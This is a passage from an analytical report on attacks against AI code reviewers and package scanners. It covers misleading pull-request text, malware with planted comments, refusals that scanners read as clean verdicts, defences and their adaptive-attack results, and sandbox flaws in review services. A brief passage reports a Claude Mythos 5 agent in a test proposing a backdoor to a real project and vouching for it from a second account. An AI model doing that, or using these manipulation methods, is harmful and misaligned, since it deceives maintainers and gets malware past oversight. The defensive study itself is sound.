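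Projects could also tell contributors less about why a change was rejected. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 159 disclosed vulnerabilities, with an attacker who could revise the code but not the text of the pull request. The attacker succeeded in 19 cases when told only the verdict, 25 when also told which code the reviewer objected to, and 33 when given a full explanation. The researchers suggest withholding locations and explanations once a security problem appears. This would make repairs harder for honest contributors, and it wouldn't affect an attacker who gets full explanations from a private copy of the reviewer. It could still help a project whose reviewer isn't available to outsiders, because an attacker would have to practise on the project itself, leaving a series of rejected pull requests that maintainers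 could notice.

### Do newer models resist?

Gong and colleagues also ran the closest replication of the Mitropoulos attack. Their attacker kept the code fixed and revised only the title and description.

| Study | Reviewer | Most revisions allowed | Harmful changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitropoulos and colleagues | Claude Code | 10 | 17 of 17 |
| Mitropoulos and colleagues | CodeRabbit | 10 | 15 of 16 |
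| Gong and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 4 | 13 of 159 |
| Gong and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 4 | 2 of 159 |

The limit of four revisions doesn't explain the gap with Claude Code, since all 17 of the original successes took four revisions or fewer. Newer models may explain much of it, but other things changed too. The reviewers in the Gong study could run the code, which the Mitropoulos team had not allowed Claude Code to do, and were told to inspect every changed part independently. The attacker could no longer use comments or commit messages. The Gong researchers were also testing this attack as a baseline for their own, so they had less reason to make it as effective as possible.

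Even the 13 approvals may not all be due to persuasion. In another part of the study, Sonnet 5 approved about ten of the same 159 changes on first submission, with a neutral description. At most three of those ten are among the 13, so which changes get approved probably depends largely on chance.

A reviewer that resists persuasive text can still be deceived by the code. When the attacker could revise the code but not the text, it succeeded in 33 of 159 cases against Sonnet 5 and 25 against GPT-5.5. Successes against Sonnet 5 rose to 70 when the attacker could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer. Claims that achieved little alone were much more effective when combined with code changes. Removing the text would at best undo only that extra effect.

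*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on about 1,000 pull requests that reintroduced known vulnerabilities under 15 kinds of misleading description. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more under every kind, while weaker models rejected less than 40% under some. To make the set hard, the researchers discarded every pull request that two small models had both rejected. Those two models were among the eight, so they scored worse than they would have on the full set.

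Each attacker in this test had only one attempt, so the stronger models' results don't show much about how well they would resist an attacker who could retry in private. Good reviewers differed from the others by checking the description against the evidence. Reviewers often caught claims that the proposed change itself contradicted, but the weaker ones tended to accept claims they had no way to check. Melo and colleagues recommend that a reviewer first list the author's claims, then test each one against the code, the project's history or independent evidence, and give no weight to any that can't be tested.

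A stronger model also helped less than one might hope. Gong and colleagues took the 33 cases in which revised code had got past Sonnet 5 and repeated the attack against other reviewers. Claude Fable 5.1 stopped 18, and Sonnet 5 stopped 23 when instructed to check whether the change removed the underlying flaw. Neither rejected any of the 33 genuine fixes. However, the researchers had picked these cases because Sonnet 5 failed on them with its original instructions, and they didn't repeat the attack with those instructions. Since verdicts vary from run to run, it would probably have stopped some of the 33 on a second try, so these counts likely overstate the benefit of the stronger model and of the new instructions.

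## Malicious packages written for AI scanners, and reviews that return no verdict

Researchers wrote the misleading pull requests in those experiments, but real attackers have also begun putting text aimed at AI reviewers into malware. Security companies have described several cases since late 2025, nearly all of which show only that an attacker tried. Proving that the text worked would require records of a scanner in everyday use reading it and letting the malware through, and none of the companies presents such records. This is only weak reassurance, because a package that got through would be less likely to be reported.

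### The first attempts

The npm package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, uploaded in February 2024, imitates a popular tool for checking JavaScript and steals passwords and access keys when installed. In late 2025, the security company Koi found that version 1.2.1 contained a line of text telling AI tools that the code was safe. The program never uses that line, so its only plausible purpose is to influence a reviewer.

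The upload date doesn't show when the attacker added the text, which could be much newer than the package. OpenSSF's package-analysis tool identified version 1.1.6 as malicious on 20 February 2024, and the attacker published version 1.2.1 some time after that.

Koi says it doesn't know whether the text fooled any tool. The Hacker News found the package still available in December 2025, with 18,988 downloads. It may have lasted that long simply because, by Koi's account, npm never removed it and vulnerability databases listed only the version that OpenSSF had caught, so later versions carried no warning.

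Outside package registries, Fetterman (2026) of Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, traces the practice to a script from January 2025 in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*. Talos calls the script the first malware of this type. It gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and a comment in it falsely describes it as harmless. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread doesn't show that it works.

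### One campaign with several names

The best-documented case comes from a family of worms, programs that spread by copying themselves. Security companies use four names for it, sometimes interchangeably.

| Name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud | The original worm, which stole credentials through npm packages from late 2025; also the whole family |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | A more automated version that struck npm, PyPI and other registries on 11 May 2026 |
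| Miasma | A variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, mainly on npm |
| Hades | The PyPI branch, which Socket reported in June 2026 |

The dates for the first two come from Cloudsmith. SC Media separates Miasma from Hades by registry, but Socket, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026), considers Hades a branch of the same lineage rather than a separate incident. Both names come from labels that the malware put on the GitHub repositories where it stored stolen data. Shared code and methods link the waves, but they don't prove that the same people were behind all of them.

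Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reports 471 malicious package versions in the campaign, 411 on npm and 60 on PyPI. The number of packages containing text for AI reviewers may be much smaller.

Companies also disagree about what the text was for. The security company StepSecurity found text in Hades packages asking AI reviewers to rate the package safe. The sample that JFrog reported in June, which Cohen links to Miasma, never asks for a safe verdict and seems designed to prevent any verdict at all. The two companies probably examined different files. (The campaign also tried to make AI coding assistants run its code, which is a separate problem.)

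### JFrog's test of one file

JFrog gave its sample to several models in the ways people ordinarily use them, including through chatbots, a coding agent, a model on a local computer, and APIs, which let other programs send requests to a model. The sample contained text that set off a safety filter.

| Model | Access route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Chatbot, API and Claude Code | Refused by every route |
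| Gemini | API | Refused |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Not specified | Found the malware and the planted text |
| Qwen | Local computer | Found the malware and the planted text |

According to Cohen, the filter is separate from the model. It checks the model's input and output, and substitutes a refusal if it detects a forbidden subject. A provider can filter one access route and not another, which would explain why Gemini found the malware when used through its chatbot but gave no answer through the API.

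In the blocked cases, the models had apparently interpreted the file correctly. Cohen saw answers that mentioned the disguised code, and even the planted text, before the filter replaced them with a refusal. The attacker hadn't changed the model's assessment of the file, but the person who asked for the review never received it.

The test doesn't isolate the filter's effect, however, because Gemini's chatbot and API may also have differed in model version or built-in instructions. Cohen also doesn't describe a run without the added text. Safety filters look for malware too, so the malicious code itself might have caused some of the refusals. Stripping out comments would help only if the comments were the cause.

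Cohen warns that the results apply to the configurations tested at the time and will change as vendors adjust their filters, so they are a poor guide to which model to buy now. But they show that a team should test a scanner through the access route it will use in practice. A team that tried this file in Gemini's chatbot and then built its scanner on the API would have been badly misled.

### What later reports add

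AWS warned about such attacks in *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published on 29 July 2026, according to MeriTalk, and revised on 11 August. The report says that attackers are beginning to probe AI-based code systems and are writing malware for AI reviewers to approve, but it names no package written for that purpose. Its only statement about hidden instructions for scanners is that Amazon expects to see more of them. The report shows that Amazon takes the threat seriously, but it is poor evidence of how common these attacks are.

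In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude Mythos 5 agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project during a cybersecurity test, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent reportedly vouched for the code from a second account before the maintainer closed the pull request.

A month later, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described a script containing text meant to set off a safety filter. A Russia-aligned group had used the script against a target in Ukraine. The script wasn't a package, but it shows that the idea had spread beyond the Shai-Hulud worms. ESET infers the purpose from the text and doesn't report that any scanner stopped working.

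Fetterman's article, from October, comes closest to giving a success rate. From January 2025 to July 2026, Talos collected 84 malware samples, in four families, that contained text written for AI tools. In its tests, the best techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The typical text presumably did worse, and a real scanner may have other checks that would catch the malware anyway. Still, 35% is far too high for anyone to rely on a single model's verdict.

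### Planted text as a warning sign

Text aimed at an AI reviewer can also reveal an attack. Koi's scanner flagged the npm package because of the planted line, and Koi's researchers then found the code that stole credentials. Cohen recommends treating such text as evidence against a file, whatever the model concludes about the rest of it.

Fetterman goes further and argues, too optimistically, that the text is always detectable because it has to be readable. A simple search will find a comment that attackers copy word for word, but a scanner can't flag every readable sentence, so it has to tell manipulation from ordinary explanation. For example, the persuasive pull-request descriptions that fooled Claude Code and CodeRabbit had to pass for normal descriptions of a change.

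Some honest packages also contain suspicious text. A library that detects prompt injection needs examples of it for testing, and many projects include instructions for AI coding assistants. A scanner can reduce false alarms by looking specifically for text meant to influence a security review.

Suppose 300 of npm's 30,000 daily packages are malicious, and such text appears in 2% of the malicious packages and 0.05% of the harmless ones. The scanner would flag 6 malicious packages and about 15 harmless ones. A flagged package would have a 29% chance of being malicious, compared with 1% for a package picked at random. That would justify having a person review it, but not blocking it automatically. The absence of such text would be almost no evidence that a package is harmless, since 294 of the 300 malicious packages wouldn't have it.

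### From a model's answer to a decision

A language model produces text, so a program has to extract a verdict the gate can use. The program might require a fixed format with a field that must say either "malicious" or "clean". It should check that the model finished its answer, then that the answer has the right format, and only then read the verdict. If the model reviewed each file separately, the program also has to combine those verdicts into one for the whole package.

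An ordinary programming shortcut can make a scanner treat a missing answer as a clean result. The programmer may never have considered how to handle a refusal. For example, a program may start with an empty list of problems and add each one the model reports. If the model refuses to answer, the list stays empty, just as it would for a harmless file, and the program lets the package through. Scanners that use scores can fail in the same way if they treat a missing score as zero.

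A safer program starts every file at "no verdict" and changes that only when it receives a complete and valid answer. It then combines the files in this order:

1. If any file is malicious, the package is malicious.
2. Otherwise, if any file has no verdict, the package has no verdict.
3. The package is clean only if every file that needed a review came back clean.

With nine clean files and one refusal, the package therefore has no verdict. A program that only checked the answers it received for a malicious file would pass the package.

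| Outcome | What the program has | Safe handling |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | A complete answer that reports malware | Hold the package for a person to confirm, or block it if the detector's false positive rate is low enough |
| Clean | A complete answer covering everything that needed review | Count it as one piece of evidence and apply the other checks |
| Refusal | A message declining the task, or a notice from a safety filter | Record no verdict, look for planted text, and send the file to other tools or a person |
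| Timeout | No answer within the time limit | Try again a fixed number of times, then hold the package |
| Incomplete reading | An answer based on only some of the material | Keep any malicious finding, but don't apply a clean verdict to the unread part; review that part separately |
| Malformed answer | Text without a usable verdict | Ask again once, never guess the verdict, then hold the package |

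Retrying a review makes more sense after a timeout than after a refusal. An overloaded service may recover within a minute, while a safety filter will probably block the same file again. A different model might read it, as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen did in JFrog's test. But switching automatically would give attackers some control over which model reviews their code. If the second model is weaker, an attacker could provoke a refusal from the first to reach it. The refusal should therefore still count as a warning, even if the second model finds nothing wrong.

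It is harder to recognise when a model has read only part of the code, because it may still return a confident answer in the right format. ESET describes an npm package whose main file put a huge amount of repetitive filler ahead of its malicious script, apparently to use up the model's context window. ESET also warns that scanners may cut off or only partly process files with an unusual structure. The model's answer may not show that this happened, so the program that sends it the code needs to record which files it sent and how much of each.

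Even a model that reads every line of a package may not have all the evidence. AWS reports that attackers increasingly split an attack across several packages that each look harmless. Others encrypt the harmful part and keep the key elsewhere, or have the package fetch code from a server they control. A good scanner would list encrypted content and code from outside the package as unread, because a "clean" verdict would otherwise mean only that the visible part looked harmless.

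### Why a missing answer can't count as clean

Let *u* be the share of malicious packages that get no verdict, and *r* the recall on the rest. If the gate treats a missing verdict as clean, then

overall recall = (1 − *u*) × *r*

For a model with a recall of 95% on the packages it judges, the results would be as follows.

| Malicious packages with no verdict | Overall recall |
|---|---|
| 1% | 94.1% |
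| 30% | 66.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

The first row might describe occasional network trouble, which does little harm. The second is plausible, since 30% of the answers about malware's behaviour in the Ryan study were unusable even though nobody was trying to cause failures. The last row describes an attacker who can reliably provoke a refusal. A better model raises *r*, but this makes no difference when *u* is 100%.

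If the gate instead holds every package that receives no verdict, attackers can no longer get malware published by provoking a refusal. A refusal draws extra attention to the package, provided that whoever checks it doesn't approve it without examining it.

### What blocking every failure costs

Holding packages whose reviews fail would also delay harmless ones. Suppose again that 29,700 of npm's daily packages are harmless, and that the review fails on 1% of them. The registry would hold 297 harmless packages a day, about as many as it would with a false positive rate of 1%, which GitHub considers too disruptive. Checking them at one minute each would take about five hours a day, and examining disguised code properly takes much longer. If 30% of reviews failed, the registry would hold 8,910 harmless packages a day.

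Retries could remove many of these. If every failure were a temporary fault, and a second attempt had an independent 1% chance of failing, only about three harmless packages a day would remain. But retries won't help with a file that is too large or that sets off a filter every time. Harmless security tools and large bundles of code would be held up repeatedly.

If the model's provider went offline for two hours, a registry that blocked every package whose review returned no verdict would also stop about 2,500 packages. Some of those might fix vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting, so blocking them would leave users exposed.

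Attackers could also exploit the human review queue. ESET points out that they might cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review. Someone who uploads hundreds of packages that provoke refusals could overwhelm staff, and tired reviewers may start approving packages without reading them. A registry could limit how much of the queue one publisher can occupy, although an attacker with many accounts could get around that.

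A temporary hold does much less harm than a permanent block, because users can usually keep using the previous version in the meantime. Security fixes are the exception, so failed reviews of those should go to the front of the queue.

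## Keeping untrusted text away from the judgement

A gate that handles refusals correctly can still receive a complete, well-formed verdict that is wrong because text from the code's author misled the model. Developers can try to make the model less likely to accept the text's claims, or arrange the review so the text has less chance to affect the verdict. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested both approaches on the same flaws.

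### Four defences on 125 flaws

The test used 125 C and C++ functions with a null-pointer flaw, where the program may try to use a memory address it never received, which usually makes it crash. A coding model wrote the functions from descriptions of real ones in which developers had fixed such a flaw. A second model confirmed that each new function contained the flaw.

Four detectors reviewed the functions. OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are small models trained to find vulnerabilities. Vul-RAG, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, retrieves similar past flaws from a library and compares the function with them. VulTrial has GPT-4o play several roles: one agent looks for flaws, another defends the code, a third summarises the dispute, and a review board decides.

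On code without misleading comments, the detectors found between 105 and 115 of the 125 flaws. Adaptive false comments then reversed more than 90% of each detector's correct findings. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried four defences:

1. Instructions. The prompt tells the detector to treat every comment as untrusted and to base its verdict only on the code. The detector still receives the code and the comments together.
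2. Code first. Within the same prompt, the detector must reach a verdict from the code alone. It may then revise that verdict only if it finds a genuine mistake in its reasoning.
3. Separate call. A program strips out the comments and sends the bare code to the detector. In a second call, the detector receives that analysis along with the original, commented code, and gives the final verdict.
4. Filter. Before the review, another language model reads each comment and decides whether the visible code can confirm it. The system deletes the comments that the code can't confirm, and the detector sees only the rest.

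The table shows the share of correct detections that the attacker reversed after adapting to each of the first three defences.

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Instructions | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100% |
| Separate call | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |

### Why instructions did so little

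Telling the detectors to distrust comments made almost no difference to three of the four and may have slightly hurt the other, VulnLLM-R. The attacker's first comments succeeded against 70.8% of the flaws with the instruction and 62.8% without it, but after the attacker adapted them, the difference was only three flaws out of 113.

The detectors' explanations suggest a reason. They often described a comment as untrusted and cited the instruction, but the detectors relied on the comment anyway. OpenVul and VulTrial then restated the comment's claim as an established fact. As in the Shahriar study, the text's influence still depended on the model's judgement.

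Asking the detector for a code-only verdict first has the same weakness. The comments are already in the prompt when it writes that verdict, so they can influence it too.

Instructions more than halved the attacker's success against Vul-RAG, and did slightly better than the separate call. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's summary, which calls prompt-level protection limited, largely overlooks this exception. When told to distrust comments, Vul-RAG searched the code for evidence that supported them. That may be why it did better, since the code often contains no evidence for a false claim.

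Instructions seem to work much better against an attacker who doesn't adapt. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested five commercial models on short programs with fixed false comments. The comments caused 14 misses with an ordinary prompt, ten with a prompt that prescribed a step-by-step method for tracing data through the code, and four with a prompt that told the models to treat comments as untrusted.

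Fixed comments are a weak test, though. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru used one simple, fixed comment against the undefended detectors, it reversed only 2.6% to 17.3% of the detectors' correct findings. A team that checks its prompt against a fixed list of false comments could easily conclude that the prompt works, even though the comments would mostly have failed without it.

### When a later stage overturns the isolated result

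The separate call protected VulnLLM-R completely and roughly halved the attacker's success against OpenVul, but it barely helped VulTrial. The detector's first call doesn't include the attacker's comments, so they can't influence it, though they can still affect what happens to its result.

In VulTrial, the isolated analysis goes into a debate meant to challenge earlier findings. The agent that defends the code can use the false comment as an argument, and the review board may decide that the original analysis was mistaken. Vul-RAG searches its library again after the isolated analysis, and the past flaws it retrieves count as new evidence that can override the first result.

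The attacker also exploited this more successfully after adapting its comments. Against VulTrial with the separate call, the first comments succeeded in 60.0% of cases, and adaptation raised that to 96.2%. Against OpenVul, the success rate rose from 18.3% to 49.6%. Testing only the first attempt would have made the defence look far stronger than it was.

VulnLLM-R's 0.0% was measured only on vulnerable code, so a detector that flagged every function would also score 0.0%. Wu and Nita-Rotaru report no false positive rates for the defences, so their results don't show whether VulnLLM-R could still recognise harmless code.

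A stricter design would let later stages add alarms but never cancel one. The gate would flag the code if either the isolated analysis or the full review found a problem. If the isolated analysis has a recall of *r*, then

overall recall ≥ *r*, whatever the comments claim

VulTrial's debate could then still find flaws that the isolated analysis had missed, but it couldn't dismiss the ones already found. This would cause more false alarms. If each review wrongly flags 5% of harmless code, the combination flags between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. An honest comment explaining why odd-looking code is safe could no longer prevent an alarm, although a person checking the alarm could still read it.

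Thornton tested a version of this rule by running four models with and without comments and counting a flaw as found if either run found it. Average detection was 96.1%, compared with about 92.5% for a single run with false comments. Some of that gain arose because the defence tests included three extra sets of comments that existed only for 30 of the 100 programs, and those 30 were easier. Running every review twice also doubles the cost, and Thornton didn't measure false alarms.

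### Filtering out unverifiable comments

The filter produced the best numbers in the Wu experiment. It let through 2.5% of the attack comments written for OpenVul, 2.8% for VulnLLM-R, 0.4% for Vul-RAG and 0.6% for VulTrial. These figures can't be compared directly with the others, which measure something else.

The other defences were tested against an attacker who could see the detector's response and revise the comments, but the filter was tested only on comments saved from earlier attacks. The attacker had written those comments to persuade a detector, and nobody tried to write comments that would get past the filter.

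The unit is different too. The percentages must count comments, because Vul-RAG's 0.4% would be less than half a flaw out of 111. The attacker had up to ten comments per flaw. If each of ten had an independent 2.5% chance of getting past the filter, at least one would get through for about 22% of flaws. The real share is probably lower, because a filter that rejects one comment about a flaw will tend to reject similar ones. Some of the comments that got through might also have failed to fool the detector. Even so, "under 3%" makes the filter sound more effective than it is.

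The larger doubt is that the filter is itself a language model reading untrusted text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar filter, a small model that deletes planted instructions from emails, web pages and other data before an AI agent reads them. When its developers wrote attacks by hand to target the filter directly, at most 1% succeeded, but 83% succeeded when they used an automated search that kept revising its attacks. A comment filter may not fail as badly, but a low attack success rate is weak evidence that a filter is safe until someone has seriously tried to beat it.

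Even when nobody is attacking, the rule for choosing which comments to keep removes some that are honest and useful. Suppose a developer truthfully writes that code in another file has already checked a value. That comment could help a reviewer who sees only the current file, but the filter can't confirm it from the visible code, so it deletes it. Most of the comments it keeps repeat what the code already shows. Giving the filter access to the whole project would let it confirm more of the honest comments, but each review would cost more.

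### What honest comments are worth

A program can remove every comment without a model having to judge any of them. Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected this option because earlier research found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities. Thornton also advises against it. But Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) recommends it for the scripts that customers run on the company's network, and calls automated comment removal "trivial but highly effective".

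Thornton's advice rests mainly on one model, DeepSeek Chat, whose detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when comments were automatically stripped from the code. But those comments were false, and DeepSeek had also scored 89% on the same programs with no comments. The false comments had seemed to help the model they were meant to mislead, and stripping only removed that benefit, which was small enough to be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 seemed to gain three or four points from stripping, but most of that was because the defence tests used easier programs.

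Another part of Thornton's data gives a better estimate of what honest comments contribute. The table shows the share of flaws each model found in the same 100 programs.

| Model | No comments | Neutral comments | Accurate comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
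| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 95.0% | 96.0% |

Accurate comments helped by three points at most, even though they included explicit warnings about the vulnerability. This suggests that removing honest comments does little harm. However, the programs were artificial and typically only 15 to 60 lines long. Comments probably matter more in a large project, where they may describe code that the model can't see.

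*LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (Rahman and Sakib, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The test program moved assets between blockchains and had one secure version and four that each lacked a necessary check. Five open models, one of them in two configurations, read each version 100 times. They correctly identified the missing check in 24% of runs on vulnerable versions without comments, and in 60% with the original comments.

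Most of this gain came from comments that revealed the answer. For two of the flaws, the comment beside the vulnerable function described the missing check, and nearly every model then named it. For the one flaw with no such comment, correct answers fell from 30 to 20 out of 600. Real developers rarely leave a note describing a check they forgot to write, so the jump from 24% to 60% is weak evidence of how ordinary comments affect the models' answers.

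The same experiment shows why a missing false positive rate matters. Without comments, five of the six configurations flagged the secure program in at least 93% of runs. A false comment would rarely get vulnerable code past such a reviewer, but a project couldn't rely on the reviewer to decide which changes to merge.

Honest comments may also be most useful for preventing false alarms, since they can explain why unusual code is harmless. Neither Thornton nor Wu and Nita-Rotaru measured this. The evidence so far suggests that stripping comments reduces strong models' recall only slightly on short programs, but how many extra false alarms it causes is still unknown.

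Malware is somewhat different because a malicious package's author has no reason to leave helpful comments about the attack. The tool Wyss and colleagues built for npm updates routinely strips comments, and the models still caught every malicious sample in the main test. Cloudflare tested seven models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts but gives no detection rates for comment removal itself.

Stripping the comments from a malicious script removes a warning sign. In the Cloudflare test, planted comments sometimes hid the malware, but the models' detection rate reached 99% when comments made up a large part of a file. A scanner can keep that evidence by searching the comments for text aimed at reviewers before deleting them, and passing the result to the gate separately.

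### Delimiters, filters and training under adaptive attack

Few researchers have tested defences for code reviewers against an attacker who adapts. There is more evidence on prompt injection against AI agents that handle email, bank payments and similar tasks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get forbidden answers. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success near zero. The next table combines some of those results with the DataFilter tests, all from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks.

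| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text with delimiters | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PromptArmor | Asks a second model to find and remove them | At most 2.5% | 93% | Wang and colleagues |
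| DataFilter | Uses a specially trained model to remove them | At most 1.2% | 83% | Wang and colleagues |

These attackers had advantages that real attackers might lack, such as knowledge of the defence and a large computing budget. Nasr and colleagues argue that this is the right standard because they wanted to learn whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. That is reasonable for public tools, but the 83% and 96% figures are probably too pessimistic for a private scanner.

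*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap. Across several defences on one small model, the worst result averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of the rise may come from the choice of cases, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 chosen for being vulnerable.

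Filters also differ in how much ordinary work they disrupt. When there was no attack, the agent in the DataFilter study completed 81.4% of its tasks with no defence, 79.4% with DataFilter, 72.2% with PromptArmor and 36.6% with DataSentinel, a detector that rejects suspicious input outright. A code reviewer with a comparable filter would lose parts of harmless files or refuse to read them.

Newer training methods do better. Meta-SecAlign is trained on inputs that contain a planted instruction, each paired with a good answer that does the user's task and a bad answer that follows the planted instruction. Its training formula also keeps the model close to the original version to preserve its other abilities. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula compares the two versions on attacked inputs, where the original model behaves insecurely, so it partly preserves the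 behaviour that training is meant to remove.

SecPO instead compares the trained model with the original model's behaviour on the clean input, before anyone planted anything:

loss = −log σ( β · log [ *p*(good | attacked) ÷ *p*₀(good | clean) ] − β · log [ *p*(bad | attacked) ÷ *p*₀(bad | clean) ] )

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, *p*₀ is the original model's probability, β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely. Ideally, the trained model responds to an attacked input exactly as the original would have responded to the clean one. The researchers also trained on attacks that an automated search had strengthened, whereas Meta-SecAlign used simple templates.

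An adaptive attacker allowed 800 attempts per task succeeded in 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. SecPO's model showed no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability. A method from He and colleagues trains a model to check that each action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks against it each had success rates below 10%.

Developers who test their own defences may not attack them as hard as an outsider would. *MINE* (2026) reports that its filter, which removes suspicious passages, let 4.76% and 23.20% of attacks succeed on two question-answering sets, but its developers used only one attack designed to evade it. *RAISED* (2026) is more careful and claims robustness only against fixed attacks. Its developers also ran an adaptive attack that mostly made no progress, but they did not count this as a success for their defence because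 the attack may simply have failed to get started.

Attackers will also improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that attacks collected from human testers now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The paper's automated attacker still succeeded against the Gemini and open-weight models tested, and every target became less resistant as the attacker's underlying model became more capable. The researchers had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so a complete product might resist better. SecPO's 8.8% may likewise hold only against attackers about as strong as today's.

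### How much of this carries over to code review

These agent tests measure whether planted text can make a model do something its user didn't request. A false comment usually contains only a claim, not an instruction, so the reviewer does the job it was given and reaches the wrong answer. The check that He and colleagues used wouldn't flag that answer, because a verdict of "safe" is a proper response to a request for a security review.

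Delimiters have a similar limitation. They can mark where the developer's prompt ends and the author's file begins, but the false comment and the code are both inside the file. The model can't ignore everything between the delimiters, because that includes the code it has to judge.

SecPO's approach might be easier to adapt. A developer could train the reviewer to give the same verdict on a piece of vulnerable code with and without false comments. The training set would also need harmless code with accurate comments. Otherwise the model could learn to flag everything or to ignore all comments, and a program can achieve the latter with less computation by deleting them.

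*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the value of a safeguard that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Attackers tried to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, some after more than 240 rounds, while filtering the output stopped all 15,000 attacks. A code reviewer can't use the same filter, because a wrong "clean" verdict looks the same as a right one.

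The closest equivalent for a reviewer is to filter its input. An ordinary parser can use the programming language's grammar to delete comments, whatever they say. Removing pull request descriptions works the same way. But the code's author also chooses the variable names, function names and text in strings, and removing comments leaves all of these in place. The line that Koi found in an npm package might well have survived if it was stored as a string.

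Cloudflare suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones such as "variable1", so that a reassuring name can't sway the model. But this can also hide flaws that the original names would expose. A function called "verify_signature" that verifies nothing looks wrong at once, but if it is renamed "function12", it may look like harmless code that does very little.

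## Reviewing agents with tools and credentials, and how to confine them

When the reviewer is an agent, a model that can use tools by itself, misleading text can do more than cause a wrong verdict. Tools let a reviewer check claims it would otherwise have to accept, for example by running a project's tests, but an attacker can try to use every one of those tools too.

| Power | Use in a review | What can go wrong |
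|---|---|---|
| Run commands | Run tests and analysis tools | The author's code runs on the reviewer's machine |
| Reach the network | Look up dependencies and known flaws | Private code or keys leave the machine |
| Post approvals | Let good changes through without waiting for a person | A harmful change meets the merge rule |
| Read secrets | Log in to the model provider and the code host | Whoever obtains the secrets can act as the reviewer |

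Some combinations of permissions are much more dangerous than any single permission. For example, secrets on the agent's machine are much easier to steal if the machine can send information out. Cutting off network access may not be enough to protect them, because the agent can also leak them in a public review comment.

### Flaws that vendors have fixed

In January 2025, a researcher at Kudelski Security found that a pull request could run code on the production servers of CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. This exposed secrets including keys for the company's OpenAI and Anthropic accounts, a database password and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app (Amiet, 2025, *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*). The GitHub app's key was the most dangerous because customers had given the app permission to change their code. Someone with that key could have copied private projects or replaced a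 project's downloads with malware.

Amiet's figure of 1 million exposed repositories comes from CodeRabbit's website and probably includes projects on other platforms, which the GitHub key couldn't access. The app's 80,000 installations, each covering at least one repository, are a more reliable figure. GitHub's access tokens for the app expire quickly, but that offered little protection because anyone with the private key could keep making new ones.

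CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that one analysis tool had been running outside the company's sandbox by mistake. CodeRabbit switched the tool off within an hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours, and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. It also added automatic checks that stop any service from going live outside the sandbox. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

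While Amiet's code was running on the server, CodeRabbit's AI reviewed the same pull request and correctly warned of a critical security risk in a comment, but the code had already obtained the keys.

Tenable (2026) reported a comparable flaw in Anthropic's GitHub action, which runs Claude on a project's build service. Once a privileged user had started the action on a pull request, the pull request's author could run commands with access to all the workflow's secrets. Version 1.0.78 fixed this. Neither flaw required the attacker to deceive a model, so using a model immune to prompt injection would not have prevented either attack.

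Another review service, Qodo, had a similar problem. In *How We Exploited Qodo*, Amiet (2026) reports obtaining an administrator key for the company's cloud account and says an attacker could have gained write access to customers' repositories. Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* says the company has fixed the flaw and found no sign that anyone exploited it.

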